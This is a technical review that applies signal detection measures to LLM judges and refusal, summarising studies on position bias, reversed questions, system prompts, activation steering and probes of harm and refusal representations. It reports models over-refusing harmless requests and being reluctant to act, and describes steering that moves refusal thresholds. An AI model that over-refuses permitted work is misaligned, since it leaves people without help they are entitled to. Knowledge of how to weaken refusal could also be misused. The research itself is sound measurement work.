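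*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferred position depends on the layout of the prompt. Four models compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, all cut to about a tenth of the article's length. When the models had to pick a winner and saw each pair in both orders, they chose the same position both times for 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. With the article at the bottom, the figures were 7% and 26%. A position preference measured with one prompt layout therefore can't be used to correct choices made with another.

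The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position matters most when the texts are close in quality. The model of evidence predicts this. With a position preference of 0.98, a grader with a d′ of 1.97 picks the same position in both orders for 22% of pairs. That share rises to 51% if the two texts are equally harmful on average.

When each text appears in several pairs, the analyst can fit one model to all the choices. *DIAL* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength and predicts choices from the difference in strength. It adds a term for the order of the items in each pair. To test for aversion, the analyst could then compare the strengths of harmful and harmless texts on each kind of topic.

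### Ties and identical texts

Letting the grader answer "equal" instead of forcing a choice brings back a threshold, because the grader has to decide how large a difference is worth reporting. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They gave 204 comparisons to Qwen2.5-32B, once with neutral instructions and once with strict ones. In each comparison, one answer was better according to the dataset's labels.

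| Instructions | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 |

With ties counted as errors, accuracy fell from 82% to 59%, but with ties excluded, it rose from 83% to 88%. Much of the apparent loss of ability therefore came from the model calling ties more readily. An aversive topic could also make a model call more ties, so an experimenter who wants to measure d′ should not offer that option.

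An "equal" option doesn't reliably fix position bias either. Zarei and colleagues found that adding one increased inconsistency between the two orders in six of eight combinations of model and layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70% in the layout with the article at the top. When the models compared the summaries on separate criteria, the option worked better combined with a written analysis of each summary, and together they cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But the models then answered "equal" in both orders for more than half of the comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%.

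Experimenters can test directly for biases unrelated to content by making the grader choose between two copies of the same text. Only a preference for a position or its label can then determine the choice. With random sampling switched off, the grader will pick the same position every time, even if the preference is tiny, so experimenters need the probabilities of the two answers to measure how strong the preference is.

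Usami and colleagues had four models each judge 102 pairs of identical answers, with ties allowed, under neutral and strict instructions. They call any verdict other than a tie "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark. gpt-oss-120b declared two false winners under neutral instructions, and there were none in the other seven conditions.

Passing this test doesn't rule out position bias. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank texts, apparently because it recognised them as copies. But on 60 pairs of differently worded texts of equal quality, it chose the same position in both orders 58 times and the same text only twice. (It also picked a winner in all 80 trials with two blank texts, so including those in the average for identical pairs would have given a false preference rate of 67%, although the rate for non-blank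 pairs was zero.) A forced-choice experiment is therefore better checked with different texts that people rate as equally harmful, shown in both orders and on both kinds of topic.

### Reversing the question

The experimenter can also keep the single text and reverse the question. The grader answers "Is it harmful?" and, in a separate call, "Is it harmless?" A yes to the first question or a no to the second counts as a verdict of "harmful", and the analyst calculates c for each wording.

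Let τ be the grader's threshold if it has no preference between the words "yes" and "no", and let b be its preference for "no". If it prefers "yes", b is negative. A preference for "no", which Braun found in several models, makes a "harmful" verdict less likely on the first question and more likely on the second. The two measured thresholds are

"Is it harmful?": τ + b

"Is it harmless?": τ − b

τ is half their sum, and b is half their difference. In the next table, the grader is not biased toward either word on neutral topics but is biased toward "yes" on aversive ones.

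| Topic | Question | H | F | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Is it harmful? | .69 | .07 | +0.49 |
| Neutral | Is it harmless? | .69 | .07 | +0.49 |
| Aversive | Is it harmful? | .93 | .31 | −0.49 |
| Aversive | Is it harmless? | .81 | .14 | +0.11 |

On aversive topics, half the sum of −0.49 and +0.11 is −0.19, and half the difference is −0.30. Of the 0.98 drop measured with the first question alone, 0.68 is therefore a fall in the threshold τ, and the other 0.30 is a bias toward answering "yes". The earlier comparison of "harmful" with "well argued" separates the same two effects, but reversed wording needs only one property.

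Reversing the question cancels the bias toward answering "yes" because "yes" supports opposite verdicts in the two versions. Aversion to the topic supports the same verdict in both, so it remains in the sum of the thresholds. The remaining 0.68 could be an evidence shift or a decision shift.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured these word preferences in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* by asking 14 graders opposite questions. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of texts when asked whether they were toxic or non-toxic, and on 10.7% when asked whether an answer gave or avoided usable guidance for a prohibited goal. Random variation alone does not explain these contradictions, because GPT-5-mini's rate averaged 5.7% across four tasks, while its verdicts differed between repeated runs of the same prompt in only 0.8% of cases. The Llama models tended to answer yes and OpenAI's tended to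 answer no.

For a grader with a d′ of 1.97 and τ at the midpoint, a word preference of 0.1 would make 5% of verdicts contradictory. The better graders' preferences are therefore probably small compared with a topic effect of 0.98, but Hwang and colleagues don't report hits and false alarms for each wording, so the preferences can't be calculated exactly. Some contradictions may also have causes other than word preference. GPT-5 first said that one answer gave usable guidance for making a violent video game because it listed specific design elements. When the question was reversed, GPT-5 said that the answer avoided such guidance because the answer was too generic. The reversed question seems to have changed what the grader looked for.

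The wording of the reversed question also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on whether conclusions followed from statements with words such as "probably" and "might", mostly without letting them reason first. Accuracy was 52% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 34% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%. "Is it not correct that …?" can sound like a request for agreement, so "Is it harmless?" is a safer reversal than "Is it not harmful?"

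Even "harmless" may not be the exact opposite of "harmful". A grader might reasonably answer "no" to both questions about a mildly risky text, and the formulas would count this as a preference for "no". The prompt should therefore define "harmless" as anything that doesn't meet the definition of "harmful".

Reversing the question also helps with forced choices between an aversive and a neutral text. A grader may tend to name the aversive text whatever the question, perhaps because it stands out. This tendency raises the estimate of δ when the question is "Which text is harmful?" and lowers it when the question is "Which text is harmless?" If the two estimates are 0.98 and 0, the shift towards judging the aversive text harmful is half their sum, 0.49, and the tendency to name it is half their difference, also 0.49. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*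 reports that "more" and "less" pull models' answers to comparison problems towards the word used, so the questions should avoid "more harmful" and "less harmful" where possible.

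## What changes a safety-trained model's criterion, and what changes its discrimination?

Several studies from 2026 measure both d′ and c, and most of them do so while changing a model's instructions, inputs or training. Most look at whether a model refuses a request or takes an action, not at how it grades a text. When "yes" means refusing, a low c means the model refuses readily.

Refusing and grading both involve telling harmful text from harmless text, but a model can refuse a request that it would grade as harmless, or answer one that it would grade as harmful. The studies can therefore suggest what kinds of change are likely to move a grader's threshold, but not how far or in which direction. None of them compares aversive topics with neutral ones.

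### System prompts

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts came in eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking about unclear ones, and each family had three levels of detail. A vague prompt might tell the model to put safety first, an explicit one stated when to refuse, and the most detailed ones also stated what to do in uncertain cases. Ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests with each system prompt.

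The table shows each factor's partial η², the share of the variation that the factor explains after accounting for the other factors.

| Factor | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Level of detail | .014 | .188 |

Both c and d′ depend most on the choice of model, but the prompts affect c much more than d′. On average, c was 0.55 with prompts that put answering first and 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower with the latter for all 13 models. For a model with a typical d′ of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

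d′ also differed between some families. It averaged 2.46 with prompts that put answering first and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to rely on sufficient evidence. That gap of 0.21 looks almost as large as the gap of 0.25 in c, but z(H) and z(F) each depend on only half of d′, so it changes the refusal rates less than half as much. The direction of the differences in d′ also varied from model to model.

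As the prompts became more detailed, c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The extra detail may not be the reason c fell, since mentioning refusal could have lowered it by itself. The vague prompts that put answering first never mention refusing, while two of the three most detailed ones include instructions to refuse in some cases.

The evidence is weakest for the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on only 28 to 30 requests, and the set shared by all 13 models includes only eight unsafe requests. But the main finding doesn't depend on these three models. Among the ten open models alone, prompt family has a partial η² of .360 for c and .063 for d′.

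The labels are a bigger concern. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted all the responses into refusals and five other types without seeing the requests. A person who checked 105 responses agreed with 69% of the labels. More than half of the disagreements were between two types that both count as "not refused", so they don't affect d′ or c. But the person thought 27 of the responses offered safe help, and the model labelled six of those as refusals.

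A response that offers safe help doesn't count as a refusal, even if it withholds everything dangerous. So a prompt that makes a model suggest a safe alternative instead of flatly refusing raises c, even though the user gets no more harmful information than before.

### Questions with a computed answer

Since criteria from different benchmarks aren't comparable, Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a test with the same zero point for every model. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise, so "yes" means acting. Two language models annotated what each tool does, and a fixed rule then computed the correct answers.

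The rule gives each situation a number v for how far it is from normal, and each tool a number m for how much it changes v. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer to normal it brings the situation:

U = |v| − |v + m|

The correct answer is yes if U is above zero. Many of the questions come in sets of four, like this one.

| Room | Humidifier (m = +2) | Industrial dehumidifier (m = −3) |
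|---|---|---|
| Very dry (v = −2) | Yes, U = +2 | No, U = −3 |
| Dangerously wet (v = +3) | No, U = −2 | Yes, U = +3 |

All four questions require the same knowledge about the two machines. A model that has learned what a humidifier does but doesn't use the state of the room will give the same answer for both rooms and be wrong about one.

Dong and colleagues put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model they fitted a curve to the share of yes answers:

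P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(U − t)))

The slope a measures discrimination. The criterion is the crossing point t, the evidence at which the curve reaches one half. A positive t means the model is reluctant to act. Qwen3.5-27B has a slope of 0.57 and a crossing point of +2.68. Its curve gives 40% yes answers at U = +2 and 6% at U = −2.

The curve describes the models' answers only roughly, because the models responded to whether the tool helped and hardly at all to how much. The median share of yes answers was 13% to 17% for harmful tools and 43% to 52% for helpful ones, whatever the size of the effect. It was 40% for tools that overshot and left the situation no better. Nine of the 21 models with a well-determined crossing point did not reach 50% yes answers at any level of evidence. Dong and colleagues therefore use t only to rank the models and to see whether each model's t is positive or negative.

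Eighteen of those 21 models were biased against acting. Discrimination generally rose with size within a model family, but size didn't determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10.

The slope also predicted behaviour on other benchmarks better than the crossing point did. Across 18 models, the slope correlated at .67 to .70 with d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The crossing point had almost no correlation with c on two of the four, and its one clear correlation depended on three models. A model's criterion in one task therefore poorly predicts its criterion in another, so a model that refuses readily won't necessarily grade severely.

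Part of the models' reluctance to act was a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. Averaging the thresholds from the two wordings removes this preference, as with the reversed harm question described earlier. Qwen3.5-27B's threshold in this run was +3.07 with the normal wording, but the average was −0.17, so nearly all of its apparent caution was a preference for "no". The same was true of two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B. The other twelve models were still reluctant to act after this correction.

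### Steering and retraining

An experimenter can also change the criterion by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal activations while it runs. Dong and colleagues found the direction by training a probe to predict each model's own yes and no answers, without using the correct answers.

They then steered five models on 600 examples from When2Call, the benchmark about calling software tools. All five called tools more often. For Mistral-Small-24B, c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and the model called a tool on 55% of examples, up from 37%. For phi-4, c fell by only 0.03. No model's accuracy changed by more than four percentage points.

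Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. The experiment therefore shows that steering can move c without much loss of discrimination, but not that it always does. On two of four further benchmarks, no strength met this condition for Mistral-Small-24B. Of 16 models, 11 shifted significantly towards calling tools, but only four of those also passed all the checks, including a comparison with random directions.

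To make the shift permanent, Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate the answers of their own steered copies, a method called distillation. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. The table shows the results on questions that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Slope: before | Steered copy | Correct answers | Crossing point: before | Steered copy | Correct answers |
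|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Imitating the steered copy made all four models more likely to act, and none of the slopes changed significantly. For Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, the data rule out a slope change of more than 0.12. A larger change remains possible for the other two models, so their discrimination may have changed somewhat. Accuracy rose by one to five percentage points because all four models had acted too rarely before.

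Training on correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. The slopes rose by 0.5 to 1.2, and the crossing points moved close to zero. Part of the shift in crossing points follows from the steeper slopes, because the crossing point t is roughly proportional to c/d′. If the slope of Qwen3-8B had risen and c had stayed the same, its crossing point would have fallen from +2.33 to about +1. It fell to −0.02, so the criterion moved as well.

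The gain in discrimination did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks, where training on shuffled answers had effects of similar size. The criterion shift carried over, with c moving towards acting after distillation in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that Dong and colleagues could score.

Much of this shift was a new preference for the word "yes". Distillation made Qwen3-8B choose to act on more FLIPACT questions with the normal wording (up 30 percentage points) but on fewer with the reversed wordings (down 11 points). On the two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, c still moved towards acting, but only by 0.04 to 0.21. Anyone who retrains a grader to say "harmful" less often should therefore also test it with a reversed question or a rating scale.

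In one case d′ rose, but discrimination probably didn't improve. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, distillation lowered Qwen3-8B's c by 1.99 and raised its d′ by 0.72. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell slightly. The ROC curve had a slope of 1.42 in z units, and with that slope the unequal-variance formula given earlier predicts that the change of threshold alone would raise d′ by 0.69.

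Reasoning before answering can also affect either measure. It significantly raised the FLIPACT slope in four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but in none of the larger ones. In Qwen3.5-27B, it lowered the crossing point from +2.67 to +1.57 and left the slope almost unchanged.

### A blank image

Even a blank image can change how readily a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to requests that never mention an image. They tested 17 open models that accept both text and images, five of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The requests came from OR-Bench, which has 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky.

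The image clearly changed c in 17 of the 22 settings. Models refused more readily in ten of them and less readily in seven. The table shows four examples, with the text-only value first and the value with the image second.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 77% → 93% | 5% → 16% | 2.42 → 2.44 | +0.48 → −0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 62% → 29% | 21% → 5% | 1.11 → 1.12 | +0.25 → +1.10 |
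| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90% → 97% | 40% → 74% | 1.53 → 1.19 | −0.52 → −1.25 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48% → 24% | 4% → 4% | 1.76 → 1.01 | +0.92 → +1.21 |

For Gemma and LLaVA, only the criterion changed. For Qwen3-VL-2B, d′ also fell, although a change in criterion alone could produce that fall if the ROC curve had a slope of about 0.6. No change in criterion can explain Pixtral's results. It refused half as many harmful requests as before but no fewer harmless ones, so its refusals separated the two less well. Overall, d′ did not clearly change in 11 of the 22 settings, fell in eight and rose in three.

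Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. To test whether the added length was responsible, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with neutral text of the same length in 15 of the settings with a clear shift. In 11 of these, the text had a much smaller effect or the opposite one. In the other four, length could explain the shift.

They also looked for the point in the model where the image takes effect. Refusals still shifted when the image came after the request, even though these models read from left to right, so the image couldn't change how they processed the words of the request. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they measured the average change the image made to the activations just before the answer. Adding this change to the activations for requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, while adding a random change of the same size lowered them to 39.

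This looks like an effect on the decision to refuse, but it doesn't rule out an evidence shift. The model could still combine what it has read into a judgment of harm after the last word of the request, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether that judgment changes. The study's main weakness is that it covers only one benchmark and only open models. It also doesn't explain why the same image makes some models stricter and others more lenient.

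### Comparing models with one another

Two other studies report d′ and c for different models but don't modify any of them. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, means it should hold back by refusing or asking for clarification, which counts as a "yes" response.

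Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 handled both versions correctly in almost the same share of pairs, 59.5% and 59.4%. But Gemini held back in 65% of the cases where it should have and acted in 91% of the cases where it should have, compared with 79% and 77% for Claude. These rates give Gemini a d′ of 1.71 and a c of +0.46, and Claude a d′ of 1.53 and a c of −0.04. Gemini was slightly better at telling the versions apart but much less ready to hold back.

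Liu and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developer. The newer Claude and Gemini models had a higher d′. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, d′ hardly changed (1.27 and 1.32), while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer DeepSeek model was therefore more likely to act, whether or not it should. The main weakness of these comparisons is that successive models differ in many ways at once. For example, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro differ in both generation and model class. An agent can also fail to act because the task is too hard for it, and the calculation counts this as holding back.

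In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted.

| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |
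| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Llama had a high d′ but the lowest accuracy, because it predicted refusals far too often. From Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, accuracy rose but d′ did not. Gondil describes the rise as an improvement in self-knowledge, but Sonnet 4 had made 60 false predictions of refusal and missed only three refusals, so a higher threshold for predicting refusal was enough to raise accuracy.

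For requests that a model refused only some of the time, d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1. This drop is partly unavoidable, since inconsistent behaviour is hard to predict. The study's main weakness is that it scores each model against that model's own behaviour, so the correct answers differ between the four models. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89% to 57%.

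### Telling a grader to be objective

A system prompt, a steering direction and a blank image are the same for every request, so they add no information about which requests are harmful. It makes sense that they mostly move the criterion. They can still change d′ by affecting how well the model uses the information it has, as the blank image did with Pixtral. The clearest gains in d′ came from training on correct answers and, in small models, from reasoning. Both can help a model use the details of the question.

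A developer who suspects a grader of aversion might add an instruction such as "Be objective and don't let the subject influence you". This instruction is also the same for every text, and it doesn't explain how harmful texts differ from harmless ones. The grader may just become less likely to say "harmful", whatever the topic. The table shows what would happen to the grader with a d′ of 1.97 if the instruction raised c by 0.49 on every topic.

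| Topic | Instruction | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | .69 | .07 | 1.97 | +0.49 |
| Neutral | Be objective | .50 | .02 | 1.97 | +0.98 |
| Aversive | None | .93 | .31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Aversive | Be objective | .84 | .16 | 1.97 | 0 |

The instruction halves false alarms on aversive topics, but the grader now misses half of the harmful texts on neutral topics, up from 31%. The gap in c between aversive and neutral topics is still 0.98, so the aversion is as strong as before. A developer who tests only harmless texts, such as museum labels, would see only the drop in false alarms and think the instruction had worked.

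If the instruction reduced the aversion, c would rise more on aversive topics than on neutral ones, and the gap between them would shrink. This could happen if the grader had been flagging texts out of caution. Even then, d′ within each topic might not change.

More specific instructions might improve discrimination by giving the grader something to look for. For example, the developer could define a harmful text as one that contains steps a reader could follow. But the more explicit prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study didn't raise d′, so a definition may not help.

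To measure an instruction's effect, the experimenter can run the four-cell test on the same texts with and without the instruction. In the probit regression described earlier, the instruction × topic term estimates how much the gap in c changes, and the instruction × property term estimates how much d′ changes.

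## Does the model represent the property when its verdict does not show it?

A grader's verdicts can be useless even when its internal activations distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. An experimenter with access to the activations can look for this by training a probe. They run the model on labelled texts and record the activations at one layer and one position in the prompt, typically a few thousand numbers. Logistic regression then gives each number a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for texts with the property and low for texts without it. This sum is a score for new texts, so a probe has an AUC and a d′, as a grader does.

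If the probe separates the texts well but the verdicts don't, the activations contain information that the model doesn't use in its verdicts. If the probe fails too, the information is probably missing, although the model could hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. We can't distinguish these cases from hits and false alarms alone.

### Between the probe and the answer

The log-odds of "yes" against "no" help to show where the information is lost. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. An internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of .96, and the log-odds did so with an AUC of .89, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.71. The model never answered no because the log-odds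 were too far above the threshold, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. Moving the threshold by one fitted amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Most of the information that seemed hidden was therefore already in the log-odds. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the probe's AUC was only .008 higher than the log-odds' AUC. Comparing the probe with the log-odds distinguishes three kinds of failure.

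| Probe | Log-odds | Yes/no answers | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Poor | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The answer doesn't use the information |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The information is missing |

The small model also had to work out where an ant ended up after a series of moves on a grid. On the longer paths, the log-odds had an AUC of .54 and the probe had an AUC of .58, so a better threshold could have recovered almost nothing.

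### A probe may find what the model never uses

The standard objection to probes is that the experimenter trains them on the correct labels, so a probe may combine the model's activations in a way the model never does. A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise its training texts, or pick up a feature of the wording that any simple classifier could find.

Several controls deal with parts of this objection. Testing the probe on texts unrelated to its training texts guards against memorisation, as does training a second probe on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance. A classifier given only the words shows how much a probe could achieve without the model's processing. Villuri and colleagues also removed the premises and trained a probe on the conclusions alone. Its AUC was still .82, so much of the original probe's success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded.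 When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones in different roles, the AUC was .59 without the premises and .92 with them.

These controls show what information the activations contain. To find out whether the model uses it, the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Human or AI?

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock combined probes, signal detection measures and such interventions. He asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. He treated "AI" as the yes response and the log-odds of "AI" against "human" as the evidence. He calculated d′ from the AUC of these log-odds, so this d′ doesn't depend on the threshold.

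The probes separated the texts well, and their average AUC was .50 when the labels were shuffled. But classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the useful cues were mostly ordinary features of vocabulary and style. The models' answers reflected these cues only weakly. The table gives d′ before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt.

| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
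|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

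Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average fall was 0.29 across three wordings of the prompt, but d′ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The decline is therefore an average tendency that doesn't hold for every model and kind of text. The rise for OLMo 3 on the textbook summaries is also doubtful, because the model gave the two answer words a combined probability of only about .30.

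Laubrock tested whether manipulations that should bias the answers would leave d′ unchanged. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average, and every shift was towards "AI". Reversing the order of the two options moved c by 0.78. The OLMo 2 base model called 89% of the chat messages AI with one order and none with the other. On average, d′ changed by 0.14 when the stated share changed and by 0.16 when the order was reversed, with no consistent direction.

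In 24 of the 72 base-rate comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so c didn't change. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, c changed reliably in all 14 and d′ in three. The signal detection model therefore fits fairly well, but the changes in d′ aren't negligible compared with a post-training effect of 0.34, which is why Laubrock averaged over both answer orders.

### Why a threshold can't push d′ below zero

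After post-training, Qwen3 had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so a random AI text got a higher "AI" score than a random human text only 24% of the time. A bias towards "human" can't cause this, because it subtracts the same amount from every text's log-odds and so doesn't change their order. A strong enough bias makes every answer "human", so the answers no longer show which texts scored higher.

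This argument holds only if the bias is the same for every text. The grader in the earlier example, which recognises only topics, flagged 90% of texts on aversive topics and 10% of texts on neutral ones. If 80% of the harmless texts and 20% of the harmful ones are on aversive topics, H is .26, F is .74 and the pooled d′ is −1.29, although d′ within each topic is still 0. A negative d′ therefore rules out a simple threshold effect only if the analyst calculates it within topics.

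In Laubrock's study, the likely cause is that models relied on cues that pointed the wrong way. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, but in these chat messages the students used more long words and adjectives, and the AI used more verbs. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt gave the models better information about the cues and improved d′ in most conditions, but didn't close the gap between base and post-trained models.

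Larger models can fail differently. In a pilot study, four commercial models each labeled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI, whichever prompt Laubrock used. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC of .69 to .90. Much of its problem was therefore its threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of only .20 to .34, so changing its threshold would not have solved the problem.

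### Post-training can also repair an answer

Laubrock repeated the comparison with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and asked the models whether they were true or false. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model and almost perfectly after post-training, but several base models still answered badly. This time post-training helped Apertus, OLMo 2 and the two Gemma models. In Apertus, d′ rose from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure, and in OLMo 2 it rose from 0.80 to 3.10. Qwen3 was already perfect, and OLMo 3 fell from 4.54 to 3.80.

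The base models may have ignored the "not" and answered according to whether the city and country belonged together. A probe trained on simple statements without "not" ranked the negated ones in the wrong order in both OLMo 2 and Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model imitates example answers, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly.

The two tasks also differ in how much the models had been trained on them. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test whether training labels matter, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles.

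| Test texts | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same collection | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of news and textbooks but worsened its judgments of chat messages. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. Its scores for individual messages correlated at .68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but at only .04 with the answers of the model trained on random labels. Word and character counts predicted the answers less well than the probe did. These results are fairly good evidence that the trained model had begun to use information that the base model already represented. They also show a risk for developers,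 since correct labels on one kind of text can teach a grader cues that mislead it on another.

### Where the answer changes

To test more directly whether the model uses this information, Laubrock copied activations between two versions of the same model while both processed the same prompt. In Apertus, d′ on the textbook summaries was 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. He then replaced some of the fine-tuned model's activations halfway through the network with the base model's. This left d′ at −0.11 when he replaced the activations at the words of the summary, but raised it to 0.41 when he replaced those at the question and answer cue that follow. By that depth, the change that lowered d′ was in the activations after the summary, where the model forms its answer.

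The two models differed at earlier layers. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations at the words of the negated statements into the base model at layer 12 of 32 transferred 82% of the repair. The base model's later layers could use these activations correctly, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement itself. In Apertus, the same intervention transferred at most 23%, so two models can improve at the same task through different internal changes.

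All six of Laubrock's main models have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Their yes/no answers often barely varied, so his d′ describes the ordering of the log-odds better than it describes the verdicts.

### Harm and refusal at different places in the prompt

For harm, the question is whether a model represents "this is harmful" separately from "I should refuse". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and opens the model's turn.

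At the end of the request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model answered or refused. A model could therefore refuse a request even though the activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues then steered the models by adding either a "harmfulness" direction or a "refusal" direction to the activations for harmless requests. Both made the models refuse. To distinguish their effects, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

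The second half of this result is weaker than the first. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words associated with refusal. If so, it would favour "No" even if it also made the request seem more harmful, and the two effects could cancel. Reversing the question so that "No" meant harmful would separate them.

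### Fine-tuning that weakens refusal

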